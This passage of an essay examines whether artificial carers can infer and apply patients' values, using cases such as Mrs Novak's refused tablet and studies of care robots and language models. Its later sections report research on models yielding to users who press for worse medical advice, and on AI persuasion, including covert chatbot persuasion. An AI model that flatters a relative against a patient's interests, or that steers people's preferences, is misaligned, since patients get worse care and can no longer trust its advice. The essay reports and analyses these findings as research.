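Preferring the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not rule out the absurd accounts and may favour some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an account's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The account in which she acts against her values is the sensible one with two signs reversed, so its program is hardly any longer. The account in which she cares about nothing may even be simpler than the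 sensible one, because a realistic description of a person has to include every bias and its strength.

People still read each other's wishes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. Designers could build such assumptions into an artificial carer, and a language model has probably learned many of them from human writing. The result shows that a carer needs prior beliefs about people as well as observations of the patient, but not that a machine can't infer values.

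This result hardly matters for the absurd accounts, since no sensible carer would think that Mrs Novak longs for the help she refuses. It matters more where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Some years into her dementia, for example, she might insist on wearing a thin summer dress in January. One carer might think she has lost track of the season, while another might think she has always loved that dress and doesn't mind the cold. A recording of her whole day might not settle who is right, and whoever programs an artificial carer's assumptions will have partly decided which view it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

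Asking doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. A carer who takes "it hurts" as evidence of pain assumes that people usually report pain truthfully. That assumption is safe for most patients, but less safe for one who tells staff what she thinks they want to hear.

### Robots that learn from their users

Recent robots learn narrower things than values, mostly how and when a person wants help. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, designed one that compares the tasks people do for themselves with the tasks they hand over. It works like this:

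1. A camera and microphone record what the user does and says, and a model that interprets images and text rates the physical and mental demands of each task.
2. The system labels tasks the user did alone as 0 and tasks they asked the robot to do as 1. A statistical model learns which demands go with asking for help.
3. When the user makes a vague request, the system lists several things they might mean. It scores each one for how well it fits the situation and how likely this user is to want help with it, then multiplies the two scores.
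4. The robot suggests the best candidates, and the user chooses.

Suppose Mrs Novak asks the robot for "a hand" while she is putting away laundry. Folding the clothes fits the situation better than lifting the basket (0.8 against 0.5). But she nearly always folds clothes herself, so she is unlikely to want help with that (0.3), and she often asks for help with lifting (0.9). Multiplying these invented scores gives 0.45 for lifting and 0.24 for folding, so the robot suggests lifting. Aliasghari and Nejat report that the robot's suggestions came to match the demands of the tasks users had previously handed over.

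The method requires little from the user, but it treats every task someone does alone as evidence that they don't want help with it. Mrs Novak might fold her clothes herself because she enjoys it, because she doesn't know the robot can fold, or because it creased her blouse the last time it tried. The record looks the same in each case, as it does with dressing. The robot at least phrases its suggestion as a question, so she can say no.

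Feeding gives a robot faster and clearer feedback. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that uses wearable sensors to decide when to offer the next bite. In a blind comparison, users ranked it against a robot that fed them at fixed intervals and one that waited for an open mouth. The sensor method received 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone and 67% when they ate in company, where an open mouth may mean that someone is talking. One participant thought it came closest to a human carer because it held back when they clearly didn't want a bite. This is good evidence that a machine can learn from a person's body when to offer food, but it reveals little about what the person values in a meal. Someone who cares most about conversation, for example, might prefer to eat less and talk more.

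Other systems combine watching with asking. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a dressing robot that changes its speed when the user reports discomfort through a chatbot. Such a robot would probably learn about Mrs Novak's sore shoulder on the first morning.

Users also have views about what a robot should learn. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), participants wanted to teach a feeding robot their preferences, such as how large to cut the food. They did not imagine it learning about their disabilities, and one said it shouldn't know about them. A robot that infers a medical condition from the way someone holds a spoon might feed them better, but it would also learn something they had chosen not to tell it. Because watching takes no effort from the patient, it is easy to forget that they may object to it.

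### Choosing the next question

Asking takes effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and give their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing. In one method, participants compared pairs of settings. They found this exhausting and managed only about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes. At that rate, the full set of 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

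When the same people said what they thought in their own words, they took just over six minutes. A language model then turned their comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side. Occupational therapists judged that the rules were safe and matched what participants had said. A questionnaire was quicker, at about four minutes, but participants found speaking freely less demanding. Free comments can also include reasons. A carer that hears "That scared me, it's too fast!" learns why the user wants a slower robot, which it wouldn't learn from a choice between two speeds. Shankar and colleagues didn't test whether people would be more satisfied with a robot that followed the rules than with one set up by the other methods.

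Seriously ill patients have even less energy for questions. In *Evaluation of a Novel Goals-of-Care Discussion Priming Tool (MyCare)*, Kimura, Ruller and colleagues (2025) gave 25 hospital patients a web questionnaire about their goals and worries. It took a median of 32 minutes, and one patient needed 101. Most said it helped them think about what mattered most to them, but patients also found the questions repetitive, and some complained that they couldn't answer them with yes or no. A conversational agent can accept an answer like "yes, but only if I can still recognise my children", but unlike a tick-box form, it then has to interpret the answer correctly.

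A carer can save effort by asking only the most useful questions. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical planning tool, PrefList, that would use a statistical model of the patient only to choose which questions to ask. In the paper's example, a 73-year-old man has lung cancer in remission. The model infers that the cancer may return and change his wishes, so PrefList asks what he would want with one year to live, and then with one month. His doctors see his answers but not the model's predictions.

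This is a good use for a predictor that isn't accurate enough to decide anything. If its prediction is wrong, the man answers a pointless question, whereas a wrong prediction about resuscitation might lead to his death. But McElfresh and colleagues warn that bias would be harder to notice in such a tool. A model trained mainly on data from older white men might select uninformative questions for other patients and never reach the ones that mattered to them.

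To choose well, a carer has to estimate how much an answer would improve what it does next. Suppose it has ruled out comfort as the reason Mrs Novak refuses help, and independence and pain are equally likely. It can hand her a dressing stick, which suits independence, or give her a painkiller and then help, which suits pain. If the suitable response is worth 1 and the other 0, guessing has an expected value of 0.5. Asking first whether touch hurts raises this to 0.9 if her answer is right nine times in ten. The question is therefore worth 0.4, minus any bother it causes her.

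Suppose she says yes, so the carer is now 90% sure that the reason is pain. A second question, just as reliable, would be worth nothing because neither answer would change what the carer did, so it should stop asking. If she said yes again, the carer would give the painkiller as planned. If she said no, the two explanations would return to 50% each, and the carer would still have no reason to change its plan.

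The calculation changes when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If Mr Doyle says he doesn't want resuscitation, the carer may need to be more than 90% sure he means it before letting him die. A second clear answer could raise its confidence from 90% to nearly 99%, which might be enough. The carer should therefore be willing to ask again about resuscitation, but not about sleeves. The calculation also has to include the burden of each question about dying, and the carer can only guess how heavily that weighs on him.

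### When the questioner shapes the answer

Because people often construct preferences when asked for them, a questioner can also influence the values it records. HealthDay's *ASN* (2026) reports a randomised trial, without AI, in 453 older adults with advanced kidney disease. Some watched a video about three treatment options and then recorded their goals and preferences. Of these, 50.7% preferred conservative care, compared with 31.8% of those who had usual care.

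More of the video group chose conservative care, but most of the difference could have come from people making up their minds. The video cut the share who were undecided from 41.3% to 13.2%, and among patients who had a preference, 58% of the video group and 54% of the others chose conservative care. The video might still have pushed people towards conservative care, since the undecided patients might have leaned another way without it. An artificial carer that explained options to thousands of patients would raise the same doubt on a larger scale.

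An AI agent can influence people in subtler ways. When Sim and colleagues had participants train an agent to make resuscitation decisions for them, nine of the 15 changed at least one stated preference. The activities they valued stayed fairly stable, while their goals of care and their willingness to accept pain or cost for a longer life changed more. One woman cut her ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after imagining life in a nursing home with little money. She may have discovered what she really thought, but the researchers had chosen scenarios that began with a treatable infection and then grew bleaker, and a different series might have led her to different ratings.

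Experiments from 2026 show how persuasive language models can be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against people's opinions on an economic policy for eight weeks. This moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

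These studies concern politics and donations, so they don't show how far an agent could shift a patient's wishes about treatment. The small effect of covert persuasion is reassuring, since a well-meaning agent is more likely to slant its questions slightly than to argue. But many people already have views about economic policy, while a patient may never have thought about a feeding tube before the agent brings it up. A slanted question might have more effect on someone deciding for the first time.

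A carer that mostly watches can steer patients too. Suppose a robot wrongly infers that Mrs Novak prizes independence and stops offering to help her dress, so she struggles into her clothes alone. A system like PARAssist would then count each of those mornings as a task she chose to do herself, and would become more confident in its wrong inference. To avoid this, the carer should give little weight to choices it has restricted, and should occasionally offer help even when it expects a refusal.

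Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates or overrides someone's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by their own values. An agent that asked Mr Doyle about hospital at three in the morning, when he was frightened and in pain, might fit this definition. But anyone who applies the definition must already know what he values, which is what the agent is trying to find out.

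Researchers can still detect some steering without knowing the right answer. They could have an agent ask a large group of patients about both comfort and living longer, starting with comfort for a random half and with living longer for the rest. The two halves should have similar values on average, so if the agent recorded clearly different priorities for them, the order of its questions would have caused the difference.

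For a single patient, a simple safeguard is to record their choice before the agent recommends anything, as Sim and colleagues did. An agent could also store the patient's exact words beside its interpretation, and ask again another day in a different way. If Mr Doyle says he wants to stay at home whether the question is about hospitals, his daughter or his last week, the wording probably didn't prompt his answer.

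## Judgement in applying values to a case

Suppose an artificial carer has learned, by asking and watching, what Mrs Novak values and roughly how she ranks those values. She values her independence but would give some of it up to avoid another fall. When the carer brings her new tablet, she says "Not now." Her ranking doesn't settle whether the carer should wait, remind her later or call a nurse.

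Judgement is the ability to see what a patient's values require in a particular situation, including when a usual rule does not apply. A carer still needs it after inferring the values correctly, because the same value can support opposite answers. For example, a patient who loves her independence might refuse a tablet. Accepting the refusal lets her run her own life, but if the tablet keeps her steady enough to wash alone, a week without it could leave her needing help.

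### Practical wisdom, expertise and reckoning

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls this ability *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He thought that general rules about conduct hold only for the most part, and he compared applying a law well to using the lead ruler of builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. People acquire practical wisdom through experience, so in his view a young person can excel at geometry without being wise. He also distinguished it from cleverness, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has, because a wise person also has good goals.

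On this account, a machine that took all its goals from other people could be clever but not wise, even if it always called the nurse at the right moment. The claim about experience is easier to test. If a machine that had learned only from other people's records handled unusual cases as well as experienced carers do, that would be evidence that good decisions don't require first-hand experience.

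In *From Novice to Expert* (1984), the nursing scholar Patricia Benner studied what experience adds to nurses' skill. She used Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's five-stage model of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as reporting every refused dose. An expert mostly sees what a situation calls for without working through rules, and may notice that something is wrong with a patient before the blood pressure changes.

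Hubert Dreyfus was also a prominent critic of AI, and the model of skill implies that a program built from explicit rules will stay near the bottom of the scale. This objection is weaker against a language model, which learns from examples and doesn't consult a list of rules. The model of skill would be doubtful if expert nurses decided no better than beginners with a checklist, and some evidence points that way. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as clinicians did in nearly all the comparisons he reviewed. But a formula uses only facts that somebody has recorded, so someone would still have to notice that Mrs Novak is pale this morning.

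In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith describes reckoning as the calculative kind of rationality at which computers excel, and he includes recent machine learning in it. According to Philosophy Now's review of his book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, judgement is deliberate and dispassionate thought that draws on ethical commitments and leads to action suited to the situation. Smith holds that all existing and planned AI can only reckon.

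It is hard to say what would count against this view. If a machine responded well to every refused tablet for a year, Smith could reply that it had only reckoned very well. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's account of judgement is highly idealised and leaves unclear when people should use AI and which tasks need judgement at all. That objection seems right for care. A tired nurse may not meet Smith's standard either, and a nursing home still has to decide who brings the tablets. The home can learn more from how a machine behaves when the usual rule gives the wrong answer than from whether it meets Smith's standard.

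### The refused tablet

How the carer should respond to Mrs Novak's "Not now" depends on facts that no ranking of her values contains. If she is doing her hair and the tablet works equally well at noon, the carer should wait. If she tends to forget and has asked for reminders, it should remind her once, at a time she chooses. If a late dose could soon harm her, or if she seems too confused to understand what she is refusing, it should call a nurse.

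The carer should also call the nurse if the patient says the tablet makes her dizzy. She started it recently and looks pale, so the nurse may decide to stop it, in which case the call supports her refusal.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose duty scores Misselhorn criticised, programmed an early robot to make this kind of decision. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they explain that a doctor first tells the robot when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, how much good the medicine could do, and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot uses this information to update its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding scores better than staying quiet, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

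The rule that compares the scores comes from cases. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give an example in which not reporting a refusal scores −1 for preventing harm and +1 for respecting autonomy, while reporting it scores +1 and −1. Subtracting one from the other, reporting is 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. Ethicists judge that reporting is right in this case. After enough such verdicts, a program looks for the most general rule that agrees with all of them. The rule it found for refused medicine favours reporting if any of these conditions holds:

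- reporting is at least 1 point better at preventing harm;
- reporting is at least 3 points better at doing good;
- reporting is no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on doing good and 1 point worse on autonomy.

With invented scores for three tablets, the rule gives sensible answers. Each number is how much better or worse reporting is than not reporting:

| Tablet she refuses | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Answer |
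|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D | 0 | +2 | −2 | Don't report |
| Painkiller she badly needs | 0 | +4 | −2 | Report |
| Tablet that prevents seizures | +2 | +2 | −2 | Report |

The system also has an advantage over a language model because its designers can trace each decision to a condition in the rule and to the cases behind it. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later tried the method in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

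But the robot can apply the rule only after somebody has scored the case. If Mrs Novak refuses her tablet because she is dizzy, and the robot still scores the tablet as beneficial, it will apply the rule correctly and reach the wrong answer. Noticing that the tablet might be causing the dizziness takes judgement, which whoever enters the figures has to supply.

Learning from cases can also produce odd results in situations the training cases didn't cover. As printed, the third condition favours reporting even when reporting is slightly worse on all three duties. No ethicist would accept that, but presumably none of the training cases ruled it out.

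The Andersons respond to worries about disagreement by limiting where such machines may work. They think a machine should not decide at all where ethicists can't agree. That is sensible before a robot is deployed, but one already standing beside Mrs Novak with a glass of water cannot abstain, since doing nothing amounts to choosing to wait.

They also propose testing a machine by checking whether its answers match an ethicist's. A machine could pass by treating Mrs Novak and Mr Reid identically, even if he wants to hear about every missed tablet and she would find being told humiliating.

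### Whether autonomy should come first

Draper and Sorell's framework for care robots ranks autonomy first, so they would give Mrs Novak's refusal more weight. They argue that an older person with capacity should be as free to take risks as a younger one. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use it.

They also distinguish autonomy, which is choosing for oneself, from independence, which is being able to act on one's choices without other people's help. This distinction resolves the puzzle about the tablet, because the choice to skip it is still Mrs Novak's if she understands that she may become less able to wash alone.

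Draper and Sorell rank autonomy first but make an exception for serious harm. They asked 123 older people and carers, in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where that exception should begin. In one scenario, a man named Louis falls often, usually gets up by himself and doesn't want the robot to tell anyone. The prevailing view was that the robot should call for help anyway if he stayed on the floor, but participants disagreed about how long it should wait. A carer that ranks autonomy first would therefore still have to judge when to override Louis's wishes.

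The decision may also affect other people. One professional carer in the focus groups said staff could not keep supporting Louis at home unless he accepted the alerts. Draper and Sorell generally put the burden of proof on carers who want to restrict an older person's choices. This seems fair for the moderately frail, mentally able people they have in mind, but is harder to defend for someone who needs help all day. Their approach gives little guidance for Mrs Novak once she has dementia.

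Care ethics suggests a different objection, that a carer neglects a patient if it accepts her "Not now" every morning without asking why. Mol's retired professor made the same point about the man who wouldn't get out of bed. But asking for a reason doesn't override a refusal. A carer can put autonomy first, and so never force, trick or wear down a patient, and still take an interest in why she refused.

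Draper and Sorell also recommend agreeing the terms before a robot arrives. Mrs Novak and her nurse could decide, for each tablet, how long the carer should wait, how many reminders it may give and when it should call. They would then make most of these judgements together at a calm moment. They wouldn't have foreseen the dizziness, so the carer would still need some judgement.

### Whether models act on the values they hear

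A language model can read a description of the case and make a recommendation, so it doesn't need a doctor to score the duties. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 changed their recommendations when they were told what a patient valued. All four models have since been replaced by their makers.

Basu used two short case descriptions drawn from real medical notes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each description came in 13 versions. One stated no preferences, and the others added a sentence such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Basu gave every version to four models, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its own recommendation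 was, from 1 to 5.

All four models reported in every usable trial that they had acknowledged the patient's values. This is less impressive than it sounds, since their instructions told them to take account of any values and included a true-or-false field for reporting it. Their recommendations moved less. Averaged over the 12 statements, the ratings shifted by between 0.5 and 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift of 4 points. (The paper also gives this as "3% to 7%", which doesn't follow from its own figures and looks like the result of dividing by 4 twice.)

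Basu expected eight of the statements to make the recommendation more or less aggressive. The number that moved the rating in the expected direction ranged from five (62.5%) for Gemini to all eight for DeepSeek. The other three statements for Gemini, and the other two for Claude, did not change the rating.

Some of the small shifts have an innocent explanation. The other four statements concerned how many options the patient wanted to hear about or how complicated a treatment they could manage, which needn't affect how aggressive the treatment is. Without those statements, the average shifts rise to between about 17% and 30%. Claude and Gemini also had little room to lower their ratings, because they rated their recommendations at 2, one point above the minimum, when they knew nothing about the patient's values. Claude's rating rose by two points when the patient wanted to live as long as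 possible whatever the side effects, and fell by half a point when the patient put quality of life first. GPT-5.2 started at 3.5, and its rating rose by half a point in the first case and fell by one point in the second.

Basu then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond more to the patient's values, using only the chest-discomfort case. The average shift fell slightly, from 16.7% to 14.6%, when the model was asked to list the patient's values before recommending anything. It rose to 22.9% when the model was asked either to score each option against several criteria or to state its own default leanings first, and with each of these prompts one more of the eight statements worked as expected. None of these changes was statistically significant. The sixth method had a second pass criticise the recommendation, but the criticism was not used to revise the answer, so the lack of any change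 says little about whether criticism could help.

The experiment used only two cases and ran each prompt once, so it can't support a general ranking of models. The models also supplied the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked them. A model could change its advice substantially and still give it a 3.

Even if the ratings were reliable, researchers would still not know how far a recommendation should move. If Mr Doyle had a chest infection that one cheap antibiotic would cure without side effects, his views on quality and length of life should hardly affect the advice. If he were choosing between another round of chemotherapy and comfort care alone, one sentence about wanting every possible week might rightly move the advice from one end of the scale to the other. A model that moved its advice by 20% in both cases would move it too far in the first and not far enough in the second.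 To measure judgement, researchers would need clinicians and patients to decide in advance what each value should change in each case, including cases where it should change nothing.

### Giving way to whoever is speaking

A model can also be too ready to agree with its user at the expense of good advice, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In care, the user is often not the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) presents 450 test cases built from clinical guidance, with 150 each about older adults, children and animals. Every case has a recommended action and a worse alternative.

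One AI model played the user, who was an adult child, parent or pet owner, and another played the doctor or vet. The researchers kept the patient's condition fixed and varied the user's messages in 13 ways. In three versions, the user either expressed no preference, pressed for the worse option or pressed for the recommended one. In the other ten, the user had one of five styles, such as emotional or practical, with or without a preference for the worse option. Each conversation ran for up to five replies, and a third model, GPT-6 Luna, judged when the advice first became inappropriate.

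When the user asked neutrally, five of the six main models gave appropriate first advice in at least 88% of cases, and the small Qwen 3 8B did so in 74.4%. The table shows how often advice that began well had gone wrong by the fifth reply:

| Model | User has no stated preference | User presses for the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
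| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The user's style alone made much less difference, between 2.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The AI judge rated most failures under pressure as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

These figures may exaggerate the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about older adults and children. On a matched set, they found that pressure increased bad advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, still a clear increase but smaller than the 46.7 points in the AI judge's ratings. The conversations were also simulated, with users who kept pressing, so the results don't show how often this happens in real families.

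For 112 of the cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues compared what happened when the patient asked for the worse option with what happened when the patient's adult child did. An adviser that respects the patient's values should treat these requests differently. A patient with capacity may choose a medically worse treatment, and a good adviser can accept the choice while still saying it is worse. An adult child has no right to make that choice for a parent who can decide. Even as a surrogate, the child should be guided by the parent's wishes or interests, not their own.

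The models gave way about equally to the patient and the child. Pressure from the patient raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points, and pressure from the child raised it by 33.4. With this many cases, the models could still be up to about 8 points less responsive to the child, but that would be a small difference given how much it should matter who is speaking. The models also seldom asked about the patient's preferences or suggested checking them. When the child pressed for the worse option, they did so in 12.6% of the replies where the advice first went wrong, and in 17.5% of the final replies where the advice had stayed sound to the end.

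This may be compatible with Basu's finding that models respond only modestly to values, because Basu's models received each preference only once. In Mishra and colleagues' study, all the models except Qwen gave inappropriate advice in only 2.3% to 8.1% of their first replies to a user who wanted the worse option. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 7.1% in the first reply to 42.0% after one more message from the user, although the patient's condition hadn't changed. Different models and measures could explain some of the difference between the studies, but Mishra and colleagues' models clearly gave inappropriate advice much more often after the user persisted than in their first replies.

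Persistence can be good evidence when it comes from the patient. If Mrs Novak refuses the same tablet four mornings running, she probably means it. If her son tells the carer four times to stop bothering her about tablets, the carer learns how strongly he feels but very little about her.

Instructions can reduce the problem somewhat. In the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the parent's preferences. When a parent with one of the five styles pressed for the worse option, the instruction cut the rate of inappropriate advice by 14.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 (to 42.1%) and 7.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol (to 32.4%), but by only 3.6 points for Qwen (to 77.2%). When Mrs Novak's son objects to the tablets, a carer that works with her every day could simply ask her.

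## Whether inferring values requires understanding

Suppose the carer asks Mrs Novak why she won't let anyone help her wash, and she says "I can manage." She may mean that she is able to wash herself, that she is ashamed of her body, or that she wants the carer to stop asking. Sceptics think that telling which she means requires understanding, and that machines have none.

People use "understanding" for at least five different things, and a carer could have some of them without the others:

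- Reliable prediction: the carer can usually tell what Mrs Novak will choose.
- Grasp of her reasons: the carer knows why she chooses it, and so how her choice would change if the reason went away.
- A working model of her mind: the carer keeps track of what she believes, wants and fears, including her mistaken beliefs, and works out how these combine in a situation it hasn't met before. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.
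- Felt empathy: the carer feels something in response to her feelings.
- A shared human life: the carer has a body that can fall or be seen naked, and will die one day.

### The sceptical argument

1. To infer a patient's values, a carer must understand what the patient's words and acts mean to them.
2. That takes human-like understanding.
3. Machines lack human-like understanding.
4. So machines cannot infer a patient's values.

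The conclusion follows only if "understanding" means the same thing in every step. "Human-like" makes a change of meaning easy to miss, because it can mean either "as good as a human's" or "of the same kind as a human's". A pocket calculator does arithmetic at least as well as a person, but not in the same way.

| Sense of understanding | Does inferring values require it? | Do machines lack it? |
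|---|---|---|
| Reliable prediction | Yes | Partly, depending on the question |
| Grasp of reasons | Often | Partly, and their stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Working model of a mind | Yes, in new situations | Not for people in general; unclear for one patient |
| Felt empathy | No, but it may help a patient to open up | Probably |
| Shared human life | No, but it supplies facts nobody writes down | Yes |

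No row has a plain "yes" in both columns. The argument sounds convincing because readers accept the first premise while thinking of Mrs Novak's reasons, and the third while thinking of feelings or bodies. The meaning changes in the second premise, which needs a separate argument to show that nobody can grasp her reasons without sharing her feelings or her kind of life.

Ordinary care suggests that carers can infer a patient's values without having shared the patient's experiences. A 25-year-old nurse may never have been frail or close to death, and a male midwife will never give birth, but both can learn what their patients care about from the patients themselves, from colleagues and from watching. Having a body does help. Someone who has stood on cold tiles in wet feet may guess why a patient puts off her bath, even if nobody has mentioned the cold floor. A machine that learns from text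 will miss things that people find too obvious to write down, but somebody can tell it about them.

### Personal reasoning and shared history

The most careful sceptics mostly make narrower claims. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) respond to the proposal for a P4, a language model trained on one patient's own words and records. They grant for the sake of argument that a P4 might predict a patient's choices accurately, but deny that it could respect the patient's autonomy. They argue that respecting autonomy means understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind a preference, and that people learn this reasoning through a shared history.

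Suppose Mr Doyle's wife died in hospital after a week of tests that he thought pointless. His daughter was there, and has heard him tell the story many times since. She knows that he minded the pointlessness of the tests, not the hospital. A stranger who knew only that he had turned down a scan might conclude that he would refuse any hospital visit, but his daughter could infer that he might accept one with a clear purpose.

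Her history with him is valuable because it gives her evidence. If she wrote the story down, a nurse who never met Mrs Doyle could use most of it, and so could a machine. She couldn't write down everything, such as how his voice changes when he gets to the tests. So a machine starts with less evidence than she has, and much less if nobody tells it anything, but this doesn't show that it can't infer what he values.

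Starke and Jox add that a prediction could be accurate "by pure chance". Chance could explain a single correct answer, but not why a system keeps being right when the circumstances change. They also suggest a useful test, pointing out that nobody would rely on a surrogate whose view on life support depended on how someone phrased the question. Language models have sometimes changed their answers in this way. Earp and colleagues rightly reply that phrasing sways people too. Researchers could put the same question to a model and to relatives in ten different wordings and count how often each one's answer changes.

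Starke and Jox also hold that only another autonomous person, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect someone's autonomy. They worry that relatives would never dare to overrule a predictor with a good record, so the machine would in effect decide. This is a serious objection to letting a machine decide Mr Doyle's treatment. But even if a person must decide, that person could still use a machine to learn what Mr Doyle values.

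Gligorov and Randall's commentary on the same proposal, *Respect for Autonomy Requires a Mental Model* (2024), comes closer to the sceptical argument. In Earp and colleagues' summary, Gligorov and Randall argue that accurate prediction requires a theory of mind that can reconstruct a patient's beliefs, desires and fears about medical matters, and how they affect one another. Gligorov and Randall also point out that fear of judgement often shapes what people say in public. Mr Doyle might tell the neighbours he will fight his cancer to the end. A system that took this statement literally would predict that he wants more chemotherapy, while one with a working model of his mind would also consider what he thinks the neighbours want to hear.

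This supports the first premise well, since it is hard to see how anyone could interpret such remarks without some model of the speaker's mind. But interpreting them doesn't require feelings or a body, and researchers can test whether a machine has such a model.

### Knowing whether without knowing why

Earp and colleagues think a P4 could be useful even if it doesn't understand patients. They distinguish two senses of "understand". In the first, a system understands a piece of reasoning if it can work with that reasoning, and they cite a review which found that most recent theorists don't think this requires consciousness. In the second, understanding involves a felt sense of how things fit together, which language models probably lack. They doubt that a P4 needs either kind of understanding to improve on how people now decide for patients.

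They compare this with medicine, where knowing that a treatment works often matters more than knowing why. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Similarly, it helps to know that a patient would refuse a ventilator even if nobody knows the reason.

Earp and colleagues also argue from the fact that relatives are often wrong about what patients would choose. If years of shared life usually gave relatives access to a patient's reasoning, they should do better. Their errors show that a shared history doesn't guarantee understanding, but understanding could still be useful, since relatives may do badly because they lack it. Researchers could test this by asking relatives to predict patients' reasons as well as their choices, and seeing whether those who got the reasons right did better on new questions.

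A thought experiment separates the value of reasons from the value of accuracy. Suppose a hospital had a sealed box that always correctly predicted whether Mr Doyle would choose a given treatment. Someone types in the treatment and a light shows "yes" or "no", with no explanation. What would Mr Doyle lack if his carers relied on the box?

The patient would never get a treatment he would have refused. This would not be luck, because the box would still be right if his circumstances changed. If such a box is possible, nobody needs to know a patient's reasons, let alone share his feelings, to know what he would choose.

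But he would lose the help of anyone who could think of something better to offer. If his daughter typed in "a glass of water this evening", the light would show "no". Someone who knew that he was afraid of wetting the bed would put a commode beside it and ask him again. The box would show "yes" for water with a commode nearby, but only if someone thought to type that in. The carers would still need to understand him to ask the right questions.

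He would also lose the chance to have his mistakes corrected. If he wants resuscitation only because he thinks most people survive it, the box will correctly show "yes". A doctor who knew his reason could tell him the real odds while he could still reconsider.

Reasons are even more useful because no real predictor is always right. If a system that is right about 70% of the time shows a patient's daughter only "no", she can't tell whether it is wrong about him. If it adds that he would refuse because he dreads being a burden, she might remember him saying that he had gladly looked after his own father and expected the same from her. She would then have grounds to doubt the answer.

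### Tests of how well models read minds

Language models do well on psychological tests about people in general. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) evaluated six models, all since replaced by newer ones, on five tests that psychologists had developed for people. In one question, a colleague is being praised for an idea stolen from Michael, and the test-taker has to pick the most effective response. The right answer is to talk to Michael's superior. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies.

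The test questions give every relevant fact and a short list of answers, whereas a carer has to notice that something is wrong before anyone describes it. The scoring also favours whatever usually works. If Michael cared more about peace in the office than about credit, he might do better to let the matter go, but that answer would lose marks. A model could therefore get full marks and still treat Mrs Novak as a typical woman of 80.

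A model can also work out what someone believes but fail to use that information. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested this in *SimpleToM* (2024) with very short stories. In one, Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket cashier. The crisps are mouldy, but she can't see inside the can. Most models could tell that she didn't know about the mould. But across such stories, GPT-4o correctly predicted what the character would do next only 49.5% of the time. It correctly judged whether the character had behaved reasonably only 15.3% of the time, often treating characters as if they knew what the reader knew.

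When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to consider the character's state of mind first, its scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%. The model already had most of the ability it needed but didn't use it unprompted. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so the gap is probably smaller now. A carer with the same fault might know that Mrs Novak hadn't seen the wet floor and still judge her reckless for crossing it in socks.

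Neither test covers one particular person's values. Park and colleagues came closer with their simulations, but they tested how well the simulations predicted people's answers and choices, not their reasons.

To test whether a model grasps a patient's reasons, researchers would use pairs of cases that differ in one detail. They would ask a patient like Mrs Novak whether she would accept help with washing from a man, and then from a woman. If she refuses out of modesty, her answer may change, but if she refuses because she wants to wash herself, it won't. A model based only on how often she refuses would predict the same answer both times. Researchers would also need to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the towels, to check that the model's predictions stayed the same.

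### What empathy adds

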